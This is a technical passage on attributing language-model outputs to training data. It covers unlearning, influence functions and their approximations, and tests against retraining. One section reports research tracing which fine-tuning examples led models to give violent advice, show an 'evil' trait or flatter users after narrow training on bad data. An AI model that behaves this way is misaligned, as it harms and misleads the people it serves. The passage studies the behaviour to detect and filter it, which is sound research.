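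Zhao and colleagues treat the recovery rate as an approximate upper bound on what the models could invent, since any leftover knowledge would help them. When they probed the models for the unlearned algorithms, between 4% and 10% of responses on average still revealed some knowledge of them. If even 4% of attempts leaked, 128 attempts would include about five leaks, so Gemma's four successes with Prim's algorithm could easily be recall. Leaks at that rate can't explain an 88% success rate with Dijkstra's algorithm. However, the unlearning used only questions about the algorithm, and writing the code may draw on knowledge that those questions didn't cover.

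The rate may also not be an upper bound. In another experiment, the researchers left the models unedited but stopped them from writing words in the algorithm's name. Recovery rates dropped by 19% to 39%, which the researchers take as a sign that the models rely on memorised cues. But these models still had all their knowledge of the algorithm, so interference alone can make a model fail at something it knows how to do. The unlearned models' success with step-by-step hints shows that they could still write the code, but it is much weaker evidence that they could still search for an idea as well as before.

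### Removing a scientific claim

*Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tests whether unlearning removes a claim or only the response to a particular question about it. Its test set covers 438 claims from 245 papers in computer science and medicine, including a group of papers retracted after 2024. All the papers come from Dolma, a text collection that the research institute Ai2 has used to train its OLMo models. GPT-5 extracted the claims and wrote multiple-choice, true-or-false and other questions about them. The researchers split the questions into two sets covering the same claims in different forms, so they could unlearn one set and test the model on both.

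They tried several methods on OLMo 3 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion). *Gradient difference* raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. *Negative preference optimization* makes the forgotten answers less likely than they were in the original model, and the version in the table also trains on a retain set. The table gives the percentage of answers that were exactly correct before and after unlearning the first set of questions, and the last column gives scores on MMLU, a broad exam.

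| Papers | Model and method | First set | Second set | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | OLMo 3, gradient difference | 94.2 → 58.2 | 89.2 → 88.2 | 58.8 → 56.4 |
| Medicine | OLMo 3, gradient difference | 78.6 → 35.8 | 66.0 → 61.1 | 58.8 → 57.2 |
| Retracted | OLMo 3, gradient difference | 87.9 → 44.6 | 84.6 → 78.5 | 58.8 → 58.9 |
| Medicine | Llama 3, negative preference | 71.9 → 26.7 | 56.5 → 15.4 | 64.8 → 47.3 |
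| Retracted | Llama 3, negative preference | 84.6 → 33.1 | 76.2 → 12.8 | 64.8 → 51.1 |

OLMo could still answer most questions about the "forgotten" claims when they came in another form. Forgetting did carry over to the second set in the two Llama rows, but MMLU scores also fell by 14 to 17 points. The method may therefore have damaged the model's general abilities.

A model might also answer some of these questions without having read the paper. For example, anyone who knows a little about fine-tuning could guess that fine-tuning a multilingual model on English job titles makes it better at ranking skills for English titles and worse for titles in other languages. Paul and colleagues therefore ran two checks to separate memory from reasoning.

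The first compared OLMo's loss on the test questions with its loss on 97 samples from papers published in 2025, too late to be in Dolma. The loss averaged 0.24 on the test questions and 3.88 on the 2025 samples. Such a large gap suggests that OLMo was trained on the older papers, but the researchers had also dropped claims when OLMo couldn't answer at least two types of question about them. That filter alone would widen the gap by lowering the loss on the older papers, unless the 2025 samples went through it too.

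For the second check, they put the four options of 10 multiple-choice questions in all 24 possible orders. OLMo answered 227 of the 240 versions correctly before unlearning (94.6%) and 114 afterwards (47.5%). This rules out a habit of picking a certain letter but not reasoning, because a model that had worked out the answer would also choose it in every order. The researchers acknowledge that neither check alone can separate memory from every form of generalisation.

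### Knowledge that stays behind

The main weakness of unlearning as a substitute for retraining is that it can suppress knowledge without removing it. Suppose the hospital's model still contains everything in the porphyria chapter but has learned not to name the disorder. A patient note with unusual wording might bring the diagnosis back, and the experimenter would record a rediscovery even though the model had learned the diagnosis from the chapter.

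Relearning speed can show that a model has only suppressed a subject, because such a model should need less training to learn it again than another model needs to learn it for the first time. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, fine-tuned small models on biology until they matched one trained on unfiltered text. A model that had gone through a standard unlearning method needed 50 steps, compared with 350 for one trained from the start without biology or related subjects, so unlearning had evidently left much of the knowledge in place.

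Even if a fact is really gone, a model may be able to deduce it. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give the example of an invented woman, Camila Flores, whose child is Wyatt Ross. A model that has lost this fact can reconstruct it if it knows that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross. *Deep unlearning* requires removing enough other facts to block every such deduction. If K is the set of facts the model knows, U the facts removed and R the rules of deduction, a fact k is deeply unlearned when

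k is not in Ω(K without U, R),

where Ω stands for everything that follows from the remaining facts under the rules.

Wu and colleagues taught four models 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, then tried to deeply unlearn 55 of the relationships, one at a time. On average, no method removed 80% of the necessary facts while keeping 80% of the others. The best result for removing at least 80% of the necessary facts also removed 23% of the rest.

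For someone trying to protect Camila's privacy, a successful deduction means that unlearning has failed. The hospital, however, is looking for new inferences, such as its model deducing porphyria from scattered facts, so deep unlearning would be useful only as a later comparison.

Current methods probably can't remove a conclusion and leave its premises intact. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) used facts from the Harry Potter books, such as that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, which follows from their having the same parents. For 100 facts, they scored how thoroughly unlearning broke the chains of other facts that supported each one, from 0 for no effect to 1 for every chain broken. In Qwen3.5-27B, four of the five methods scored about 0.8 even when they were used to unlearn only the target facts. The model had lost many of the premises along with the conclusions,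 while its scores on general exams barely changed. If it then failed to deduce that Ron and Ginny were siblings, an experimenter would have to question it about the premises to tell whether it lacked the facts or the ability to reason from them.

Deliberately removing the premises can also change the model's answers about neighbouring facts. With one method on Gemma 4, unlearning every supporting fact that the researchers had found raised the score from 0.39 to nearly 1, but the share of neighbouring facts on which the model's answer stayed the same fell from 93% to 20%. Wang and colleagues propose unlearning a *minimum cut*, the set of facts with the lowest total weight that breaks every known chain, where a fact has more weight if the model is more confident of it. This kept 84% of the neighbouring answers the same but scored only 0.58. It also depends on finding the chains, and their search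 found 1,376 valid chains in Gemma, compared with 2,794 from a reference map of the books.

How closely a fact is connected to others may help predict where unlearning will fail. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2025) found that before unlearning, four models recalled facts more often when those facts were more closely connected to others, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. They used this to build a tool that estimates which prompts are likely to make a model leak unlearned facts.

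### Giving each source its own parameters

Unlearning is difficult partly because many sources have shaped the same parameters. Ai2's FlexOlmo avoids this by giving each source parameters of its own. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, built it as follows:

1. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of public web text.
2. For each of seven other datasets, including news, computer code and academic papers, they copied some of the model's layers and trained only the copy, called an *expert*, on that dataset. The public model stayed fixed.
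3. They combined the experts with the public model and added a *router*, which chooses the experts that process each token.

Deleting an expert and its entry in the router removes that expert's dataset from the model. Because the experts never trained together, this leaves the same model that the procedure would have produced without the dataset, provided the developer skips an optional final tuning of the router. This deletion is therefore a true ablation, though of an unusual kind of model. Seven experts also allow 128 combinations without more training, so an experimenter could switch off several sources at once to deal with redundancy among them. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but changed little on other tasks.

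This flexibility reduces quality somewhat. A version of FlexOlmo with four datasets averaged 47.8 on a set of standard tests, or 46.7 without the final tuning. A comparable model trained on all the data at once scored 51.5, but it used twice as much computation. When limited to equal computation, and so half the data, the jointly trained model scored 46.3. FlexOlmo also takes more computation to run. A version with three experts outscored an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model but needed 2.5 times the computation for each token.

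Switching off an expert leaves the public model unchanged. If the hospital put its specialist texts in an expert of their own and the system still made the diagnosis with that expert switched off, the diagnosis could have come from a web page in the public model's training data. If the system no longer made the diagnosis, the hospital would still need to test whether it had kept the prerequisite skills, as after any other ablation.

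### Confining a subject to chosen parameters

Shilov and colleagues trained a single 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved the parameters of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 other units for biology. Articles labelled as biology could change only these reserved parameters. The researchers switched the reserved parameters off while training on a tenth of the other articles, so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. The remaining articles could change all the parameters. After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero.

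Some of those remaining articles also mention biology, but the model tends to store what it learns from them in the reserved parameters, where it already keeps related knowledge. The researchers measured this effect with stories in English and Spanish, reserving parameters for Spanish. The rest of the model learned about as much from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would from 965,000, or 0.7% as many. In the Wikipedia experiment, the method's penalty was equivalent to about 5% of the training computation. After the researchers removed the biology parameters, the model took 350 steps to relearn biology, as many as the model trained without biology or its neighbouring subjects needed to learn it.

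A similar method did well in a more direct comparison with retraining. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a programming language a small module each, and compared the result with models trained on filtered data. They reported the loss on each subject as the fraction of ordinary training needed to reach it, so a low figure means little knowledge. Switching off modules closely matched filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. When half the training data had no labels, the modules removed more knowledge than filtering did, scoring 0.60 on the unwanted subjects compared with 0.85. General ability fell only slightly. In a simpler experiment with children's stories, the modular model reached 0.94 on the main body of stories and the filtered models 0.96. However, the largest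 models had only one run each, and loss may not fully reflect what a model can do.

These methods can remove knowledge the model learned from paraphrases that a search would miss, but the experimenter no longer knows exactly which documents' influence was removed. They suit questions about a whole subject better than questions about a single chapter, and the developer has to choose the subject before training.

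### Which substitute to use

FlexOlmo comes closest to true retraining for testing whether a particular dataset supplied an answer, provided that dataset has its own expert. For finding out what a model would know without any text about a subject, confined parameters are a good approximation, at least in models of up to 5 billion parameters. Neither method helps a hospital that starts from somebody else's finished model. The hospital can only try unlearning, which might show whether a diagnosis warrants a real ablation but can't establish where the diagnosis came from.

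## Estimating influence without retraining

Unlearning can test only material that someone already suspects. An *influence function* estimates the leave-one-out effect of every training document on one answer, using gradients from a single trained model. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied it to neural networks.

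### Deriving the formula

Let θ stand for the model's parameters, n for the number of training documents, L(z, θ) for the loss on document z, and R(θ) for the average loss over all n documents. Suppose training has found θ*, the parameters at which R is lowest. We then give z slightly more weight in R and work out how far θ* moves.

1. With extra weight ε on z, training minimises R(θ) + εL(z, θ). At the new lowest point, the gradient of this sum is zero.
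2. The gradient of R was zero at θ*. After a small move Δ it is about HΔ, where H is the *Hessian*, a table of R's second derivatives with one row and one column for each parameter. It measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction.
3. The extra term adds about εg, where g is the gradient of L(z, θ) at θ*. So HΔ + εg ≈ 0, which gives Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹g.
4. Let q be the gradient of the answer's loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the answer. The move Δ changes that loss by about q · Δ, or −ε q · H⁻¹g.
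5. Each document has weight 1/n in R, so removing z means setting ε = −1/n. The answer's loss then rises by about (1/n) q · H⁻¹g.

Leaving out the factor 1/n, which is the same for every document, gives the score:

influence of z on the answer = q · H⁻¹g.

A positive score means the document helped, so removing it would make the answer less probable. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses the same sign. Koh and Liang use the opposite sign because they report how the loss changes when a document is given more weight, and giving a helpful document more weight lowers the loss.

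The gradients q and g alone would show whether a training step on the document also improves the answer. H⁻¹ corrects for the rest of the training data, on which the loss rises faster when the parameters move in some directions than in others. Koh and Liang tested this on a simple classifier for handwritten 1s and 7s. Without H⁻¹, every 7 in the training data appeared to help the classifier recognise a particular 7, but including H⁻¹ showed that some were harmful because they looked very different from that 7.

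### A three-number example

Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and three training examples, the numbers 2, 4 and 9. The loss on each number z is (θ − z)², so the best θ is the mean, 5. The gradient for the 9 is 2 × (5 − 9) = −8, and H is 2. A small extra weight ε on the 9 therefore moves θ by about 4ε. Removing the 9 means setting ε to −1/3, which gives an estimated shift of −1.33. The true shift is −2, because the mean of 2 and 4 is 3.

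Removing a number z from n numbers with mean m shifts the mean by (m − z)/(n − 1), but the formula predicts (m − z)/n. The true shift is n/(n − 1) times the predicted one, or 1.5 times for three numbers and about 1.001 times for a thousand, so the error vanishes as the data grow. The error arises because H still includes the curvature that the 9 contributed. Recomputing H without the 9 gives the exact shift, −2.

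For the last step of the derivation, suppose the "answer" is a new number, 6. The model predicts 5, so its loss is (5 − 6)² = 1.

| Number removed | Predicted shift in θ | True shift in θ | Predicted rise in loss on 6 | True rise in loss on 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.00 | +1.50 | −2.00 | −0.75 |
| 4 | +0.33 | +0.50 | −0.67 | −0.75 |
| 9 | −1.33 | −2.00 | +2.67 | +8.00 |

The signs are all correct. The 9 helps the model predict 6, and the 2 and the 4 pull its prediction too low. The sizes are inaccurate because removing one number out of three moves θ a long way, and the formula treats the loss on 6 as a straight line. With a thousand numbers, removing one would hardly move θ, and the straight line would be a good approximation.

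The three predicted rises also add up to zero. This holds for any answer, because the gradients of all the training examples cancel out at the lowest point of R. Influence scores are therefore not shares of credit, so the hospital couldn't use them to say the chapter accounts for 40% of the porphyria diagnosis.

### Errors that more data does not remove

The derivation assumes that R has a single lowest point and that training reached it. Neural networks generally satisfy neither condition. Many parameter settings can fit the data equally well, in which case R is flat in some directions and H has no inverse. Developers also stop training while the loss is still falling, and at that point R may curve downwards in some directions.

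*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) therefore replaces H with G + λI. G is the *Gauss–Newton Hessian*, an approximation to H that never has negative curvature. λI adds a small positive number, λ, to the curvature in every direction. In a direction with a curvature of 0.001, the inverse would multiply a gradient by 1,000 without λ, but multiplies it by about 10 when λ = 0.1. Deng and colleagues note that the results are sensitive to λ, which is hard to choose without a known right answer to check against.

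With these repairs, the formula approximates a small adjustment to the finished model instead of retraining from scratch without the chapter. The adjustment raises the model's loss on the chapter a little, with penalties for changing its other predictions or moving its parameters far. Grosse and colleagues expect this to miss larger changes in how a model develops. For example, if training on the chapter early had changed how the model organised everything it later learned about enzyme disorders, retraining without the chapter would reveal that effect, but a small adjustment to the finished model would not.

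Influence functions also tend to rank examples as unimportant when the model predicts them confidently, which Deng and colleagues list among the method's known weaknesses. A model usually has a low loss on a document it has learned well, so the document's gradient g is small. If the porphyria chapter appeared fifty times in the training data and the model can nearly recite it, the chapter's score may therefore be close to zero.

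### Making the Hessian manageable

For a model with 7 billion parameters, H would have 49 billion billion entries. At two bytes each, they would fill about 100 million terabytes, and inverting H would take far longer than writing it down. Koh and Liang avoided storing H by approximating H⁻¹q through repeated multiplications of H by a vector. Each multiplication can take about as much work as computing a gradient, if one estimates H from a small sample of the data. H⁻¹q has to be computed only once per answer because it can be reused for every document, but computing it can require thousands of multiplications.

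Grosse and colleagues used *EK-FAC*, an approximation to the curvature that is small enough to store and easy to invert. They applied it to models with up to 52 billion parameters. EK-FAC treats each layer separately, ignoring curvature that links parameters in different layers. Within a layer, the gradient for a weight is the value at its input multiplied by the gradient at its output. EK-FAC first assumes that these two factors vary independently, so it needs only one table for the inputs and one for the outputs. The two tables determine a set of directions. EK-FAC then measures the actual curvature along each direction, which corrects part of the error from assuming independence. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, EK-FAC stores 48 million numbers, compared with 256 trillion for the layer's full curvature table.

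The researchers included only the feed-forward layers, which hold most of a model's parameters and where earlier work had located factual knowledge. They left out the attention layers, which carry information between tokens. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) extends the method to fine-tuned models, such as the hospital's, and tests the effect of leaving out attention on a very small model. The accuracy score fell from 0.612 to 0.523, but the method was still usable.

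EK-FAC handles layers separately, so its score can be split by layer, and the researchers can also split it by token. In the hospital's case, the split by token might suggest whether the chapter's score comes from the sentence that names porphyria or from the biochemistry around it. It would be only a rough guide, because the gradient at one token also reflects the rest of the text.

Even with a manageable Hessian, estimating influence requires computing the gradient g for every document. Grosse and colleagues compressed the answers' gradients so that hundreds fit in memory, then scored many answers in one pass over the documents. They also tried scoring only the 10,000 sequences that best matched each question and answer by their distinctive words. They note that this misses documents that influence the answer despite sharing few words with it.

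*TRAK* and *TrackStar* shrink the gradients instead. *TRAK* (2023) multiplies each gradient by a table of random numbers, which turns it into a much shorter list while roughly preserving the products between gradients. The largest language-model experiment that Deng and colleagues list for TRAK used a model with 300 million parameters and shortened each gradient to 4,000 numbers. The table that stands in for H then has only 4,000 rows and columns, so a computer can invert it directly. TRAK also averages its scores over several models, often trained on different random subsets of the data, to reduce the noise from any one training run.

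*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses these approximations mathematically. Treating the model's output as a linear function of its parameters causes substantial error, but highly influential examples still stand out from uninfluential ones. Shortening the gradients too much can erase even that distinction. The proofs cover models with fewer parameters than training examples, so they may not apply to every language model.

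TrackStar, which researchers have used on models with 8 billion parameters, also rescales every shortened gradient to the same length. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) explains that this kind of rescaling can help because some unusual examples have very large gradients and would otherwise look more influential than they are. After rescaling, the score can only rank documents and no longer predicts how much the answer would change without a given document.

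Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution*, sample many models with parameters near the trained model's instead of inverting the Hessian. They estimate a document's influence from how its loss and the answer's loss vary together across the samples. If the models that predict the chapter well also tend to give the right diagnosis, the chapter gets a positive score. In the three-number example, sampling θ in proportion to exp(−total loss) gives the same predicted shift, −1.33, without a Hessian. The researchers say the method is currently limited to about 3 billion parameters and 50 million tokens, and it's still unclear how best to choose its settings.

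The formula q · H⁻¹g is also symmetric, so q and g can swap roles. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, train a model briefly on its own answer and see which documents' losses change. Their method, DABGO, takes ten small steps that make the answer more probable and, starting again from the original model, ten that make it less probable. A document's score is the absolute difference between its losses under the two altered models. After an initial pass to estimate the curvature, DABGO needs only each document's loss, which takes less computation than its gradient. However, the absolute value doesn't show whether the document made the answer more or less probable. The researchers have tested DABGO only on small GPT-2-style models, with training sets of at most 230 million tokens.

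### Using the record of training

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, dropped both the Hessian and the idea of removal. Their method, *TracIn*, adds up how much the answer's loss fell at each training step that used the document. A step of size η on the document lowers the answer's loss by about η q · g, so in practice they compute

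TracIn score of z = sum of η q · g over saved checkpoints,

with both gradients recomputed at each checkpoint.

In the exact version of TracIn, where each step uses one document, the scores of all the documents add up to the total fall in the answer's loss, so each score is a share of the credit, although some can be negative. TracIn handles redundant sources better than leave-one-out does, because it can credit fifty copies of the porphyria passage with what the model learned from them. The exact version would probably give most of the credit to whichever copies came first. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that this version almost certainly scores identical examples differently, because training uses them at different moments. The checkpoint version gives them all the same score.

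Earlier checkpoints also help with documents that the finished model has learned so well that their gradients are small. Garima and colleagues trained an image classifier on data with some wrong labels and used TracIn to find them. An early checkpoint was better at finding mislabelled deer and frogs, while a later one was better at finding mislabelled trucks, probably because the model learned to recognise them at different times. Many researchers use only the last checkpoint to save computation, and so lose this advantage.

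But a document can have a large TracIn score even if the model didn't need it. Suppose the model learned the diagnosis from the chapter in the first week of training, but would otherwise have learned it from a leaflet in the second. The chapter would get a large TracIn score, even though removing only the chapter and retraining the model would show no effect.

Other methods also follow the training run but estimate the effect of removing a document. Removing it changes the step that would have used it, and each later step then starts from slightly different parameters. In a direction with curvature h, a later step of size η multiplies the difference in parameters by 1 − ηh. If ηh is 0.01, less than 1% of the difference remains after 500 steps. This is one way the effect of a passage could fade during training, as it apparently did in some of Speck and Shepard's small models.

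Following the difference to the end of training requires no inverse Hessian and works even if training stopped early, but it requires the curvature at every step. *SOURCE*, which Deng and colleagues describe, divides training into a few segments and treats the curvature and gradients as constant within each. It uses EK-FAC for the curvature and estimates the effect of removal averaged over the orders in which training might have used the data. *MAGIC*, a method from 2025, computes exactly how the result of one training run responds to a small change in each document's weight, with the seed and the order of the data fixed, but it has to replay the run.

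Deng and colleagues warn that the derivations of TracIn and of most methods that track the effect of removing data through training assume plain gradient descent. Developers usually train language models with optimisers that adjust the step size separately for each parameter, so the formulas describe a somewhat different training process from the real one.

### Fitting a regression to many retrained models

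*Datamodels* do require retraining, though not once for every document. A researcher trains many models on random subsets of the data, records each model's output for the question, and fits a linear regression:

predicted output = β₀ + sum of βᵢ over the documents in the subset.

The coefficient βᵢ estimates how much adding document i to a typical training subset changes the output. There are usually far more documents than trained models, so the fitting procedure includes a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero.

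When sources are redundant, the influence estimated for each one depends heavily on the size of the subsets. In the earlier example with fifty copies, one copy adds only about 0.06 percentage points to the chance of a right answer when all the others are present. If each document has a 50% chance of being in a subset, one copy adds about 0.8 points on average. If the chance is 10%, it adds about 6 points, because few other copies are present. Small subsets can therefore reveal sources that leave-one-out misses. But a tenth of the data may contain too little medical text to train a model that can diagnose anything, and the regression still assumes that the documents' effects add up.

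The methods differ in what the researcher has to store and in what their scores mean.

| Method | What the researcher stores | What the score describes |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | Curvature tables for each layer | Slightly changing a document's weight, starting from the finished model |
| TRAK | A shortened gradient for each document and model | Removing a document, averaged over several models |
| TrackStar | A shortened, rescaled gradient for each document | A document's rank, without the size of its effect |
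| Bayesian influence functions | Each document's loss under every sampled model | Slightly changing a document's weight, averaged over models near the finished one |
| DABGO | Two altered copies of the model | How much training on the answer changes the loss on a document |
| TracIn | Checkpoints | How much the answer improved when training used a document |
| SOURCE | Checkpoints and curvature tables for a few segments | Removing a document before training, averaged over orders of the data |
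| MAGIC | Intermediate states of one training run | Changing a document's weight in that same run |
| Datamodels | The subsets and each model's output | Adding a document to a random subset |

### Which quantity to explain

Each of these methods estimates how training documents affect a chosen number, and the choice of number can change which documents rank highest. Grosse and colleagues use the log-probability of the model's whole answer. If the hospital's model writes "The patient most likely has acute intermittent porphyria", this number covers every token in the sentence, so a document that only teaches the model how doctors phrase a diagnosis will also be credited with some influence.

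One remedy is to explain the difference between the log-probabilities of a right answer and a wrong one. Suppose that removing a guide to writing patient notes would lower the log-probability of the porphyria sentence by 0.50, and that of the same sentence with "appendicitis" in place of "porphyria" by 0.49, while removing the porphyria chapter would lower them by 0.30 and 0.02. The guide has a larger effect than the chapter on the porphyria sentence alone, but the chapter has a larger effect on the difference (0.28, compared with 0.01 for the guide).

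The result then depends on which wrong answer is used for comparison. If it is appendicitis, any text that connects dark urine with porphyria could rank highly, but if it is another form of porphyria, only text that helps distinguish the two forms would.

TRAK uses the *margin*, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the right answer. This compares the right answer with all the others together. For a one-token answer from a single model, the margin ranks documents in the same order as log p, because its gradient is the gradient of log p divided by 1 − p, and that divisor is the same for every document. With p = 0.95, all the scores are 20 times as large. For a longer answer, researchers add up the margins of the tokens, which gives the most weight to tokens to which the model already gives a high probability, such as the last part of a long word.

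### Influence on a concept

A researcher may care about something broader than one sentence. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, measure how documents affect a concept inside the model. They start with a direction v in the activity of one layer that tracks the concept, for instance malice. If a is the layer's activity on a test input, v · a measures how strongly the concept is present. Putting this quantity in place of the answer's log-probability gives

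influence of z on the concept = −(gradient of v · a) · H⁻¹g.

The minus sign keeps the convention that a positive score means the document strengthened whatever is being explained.

Kowal and colleagues give the example of a fine-tuned model that answered a question about revenge with violent advice, mixed with remarks about identity checks, privacy and free speech. They grouped the training examples by subject and ranked the groups by influence. With ordinary influence functions, the top subjects included legal terms, tax relief and food. With Concept Influence, using a direction for "evil", they included slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. The researchers also report that the top subject under Concept Influence scored nearly 2,000 times as high as the top subject under ordinary influence functions. That comparison means little, because the first score is in units of a concept's activity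 and the second is in units of loss.

Retraining is a better test. The researchers fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on sets of examples that were half harmless and half bad, such as poor medical advice or insecure code. Training on such narrow data can make a model behave badly in general. They then removed the examples that each method ranked as most responsible, fine-tuned again, and had a language model rate the results for evil or flattery from 0 to 100. Concept Influence outperformed ordinary influence functions on all four sets and for both traits. The two methods' scores were only moderately correlated, at 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the four sets, so changing the quantity changed the ranking considerably.

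Kowal and colleagues also show that two much simpler methods roughly approximate Concept Influence. *Projection Difference* compares how active the concept is on a training answer and on the answer the model would have given by itself. *Vector Filter* measures only how active the concept is on the training example. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence and 1,161 with ordinary influence functions, excluding time spent on the Hessian. Projection Difference took 142 seconds and Vector Filter 57. Both methods worked well when the training examples resembled the behaviour in question, but Vector Filter sometimes failed completely when the bad examples were mistakes in mathematics.

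On OASST1, a collection of conversations written by people, Vector Filter was the best method. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on the whole English part raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of examples that Vector Filter ranked as safest gave the same 67 and an evil score of 0.8. These evil scores are all tiny on a scale of 100, so the experiment is stronger evidence about how little of the data the model needed than about safety. Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions when the researchers kept very little data, and better when they kept more than 10%.

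If the hospital could find a direction for porphyria in its model, this approach might pick up the translated leaflet and the old synonym, since it depends less on the wording of any one answer. But Kowal and colleagues tested it on character traits and fine-tuning examples, and it may work differently for a rare disease in pretraining data. The biochemistry paper could also score highly for strengthening the model's concept of porphyria, whether the model used it to work out the diagnosis or simply repeated the diagnosis from the chapter.

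## How well influence estimates match retraining

An influence score is a prediction about retraining, which researchers can check on small models by retraining them. The hospital would need to know which kind of error an estimator tends to make. It can miss the porphyria chapter, so that an inherited diagnosis looks like a new inference, or give a high rank to a document that merely mentions porphyria, so that a new inference looks inherited.

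An estimator that raises no false alarms can still mislead by missing sources. Suppose the hospital examines 100 inherited answers and 100 new inferences, and the estimator finds a source for half of the inherited answers and none of the new inferences. Of the 150 answers with no source found, 50 are inherited.

### Scoring an estimator

The most direct test is a correlation. Researchers remove documents one at a time, or train on many random subsets of the data, and compare the changes they measure with the changes the scores predicted. For a subset, the prediction is the sum of its documents' scores, and researchers call the resulting correlation the *linear datamodeling score*. They often compare only the order, using Spearman's rank correlation:

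ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n³ − n),

where n is the number of documents or subsets and d is the difference between the predicted and actual rank of each. If an estimator ranks five documents 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and retraining ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the sum of d² is 4 and ρ is 0.8. Identical orders give 1, unrelated orders give about 0, and reversed orders give −1.

A correlation over single documents gives each one equal weight, though nearly all of them have nothing to do with porphyria. An estimator could rank a million irrelevant documents well and still rank the chapter wrongly. Noise in retraining also lowers the correlation, even for a perfect estimator, as Mlodozeniec and colleagues found with their data on concrete.

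Another test checks only the top of the ranking. Researchers delete the top-ranked documents, retrain, and compare the drop in performance with the drop after deleting the same number at random. A much larger drop shows that the top-ranked documents included text that mattered. A small drop is ambiguous because copies of the deleted text may remain. In the earlier example with fifty copies of a passage, deleting ten lowers the chance of a right diagnosis only from 99.5% to 98.5%, although all ten are genuine sources.

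Researchers can also check, without retraining, whether the top-ranked documents have some expected property, such as stating the fact in question. *Precision at 10* is the share of the top ten that do. This check assumes that the documents with the property are the ones the model learned from.

### Influence functions in neural networks

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, removed 20 random examples, one at a time, from the training data of networks that recognise handwritten digits. They compared the influence function's prediction for each example with the measured effects of retraining from scratch, training the finished network further, and making the small, restricted adjustment to the finished model that Grosse and colleagues describe. Bae and colleagues call this adjustment the *proximal Bregman response function*.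 The table gives the correlations between predicted and measured changes in test loss.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Further training | Restricted adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With 20 examples, a correlation has a standard error of roughly 0.2, and random examples mostly have tiny effects that noise can hide. The individual figures for retraining are therefore unreliable, but the contrast with the last column is too large to be due to chance.

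Most of the mismatch came from three differences between the formula and real retraining. Retraining starts from random parameters, while the formula starts from the trained ones. The formula's constant λ also keeps the parameters close to their trained values. Finally, because developers stop training early, training for longer would change the model even with no data removed. This last difference mattered most in a small language model. Treating the effect as linear and approximating the inverse Hessian usually caused far smaller errors.

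Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate something other than what people usually want to know. That estimate is often good enough for finding mislabelled examples, but the hospital needs to know what a model never trained on the chapter would do. The straight-line error also rose sharply when the researchers removed more examples at once, and the hospital would have to remove fifty copies.

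Grosse and colleagues compared their EK-FAC estimates with those from iterative methods that need much more computation, and found EK-FAC competitive. This supports using EK-FAC to compute the formula for large models, but it does not show how well the formula predicts the results of retraining.

### Following the training run

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, checked two methods that follow the whole training run. They left one example out of just one training step, kept the later steps the same, and measured the change in the final model's loss.

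The largest correctable error came from assuming that models are trained with plain gradient descent. Deng and colleagues derived a formula for AdamW, the optimiser that developers usually use, which also keeps running averages of past gradients. For GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text with a small step size, the new formula raised the rank correlation with retraining from 0.48 to 0.84. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, fine-tuned at the largest step size they used for that model, the correlation rose only from 0.16 to 0.28. The largest relative improvement was sixfold, in an image classifier, but the correlation rose only from 0.015 to 0.090, which is still almost useless.

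The remaining error comes mainly from assuming that each training step's effect is linear. It grows with the step size and with the number of steps between the example and the end of training. Pretraining runs are very long, and the porphyria chapter might have appeared near the beginning, so 0.84 is probably too high for the hospital's case. The researchers also found a way to estimate the error for each example without retraining. In their tests, this estimate correlated with the true error at 0.83 to 0.89, so it could at least flag unreliable scores.

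### Recovering fine-tuning examples

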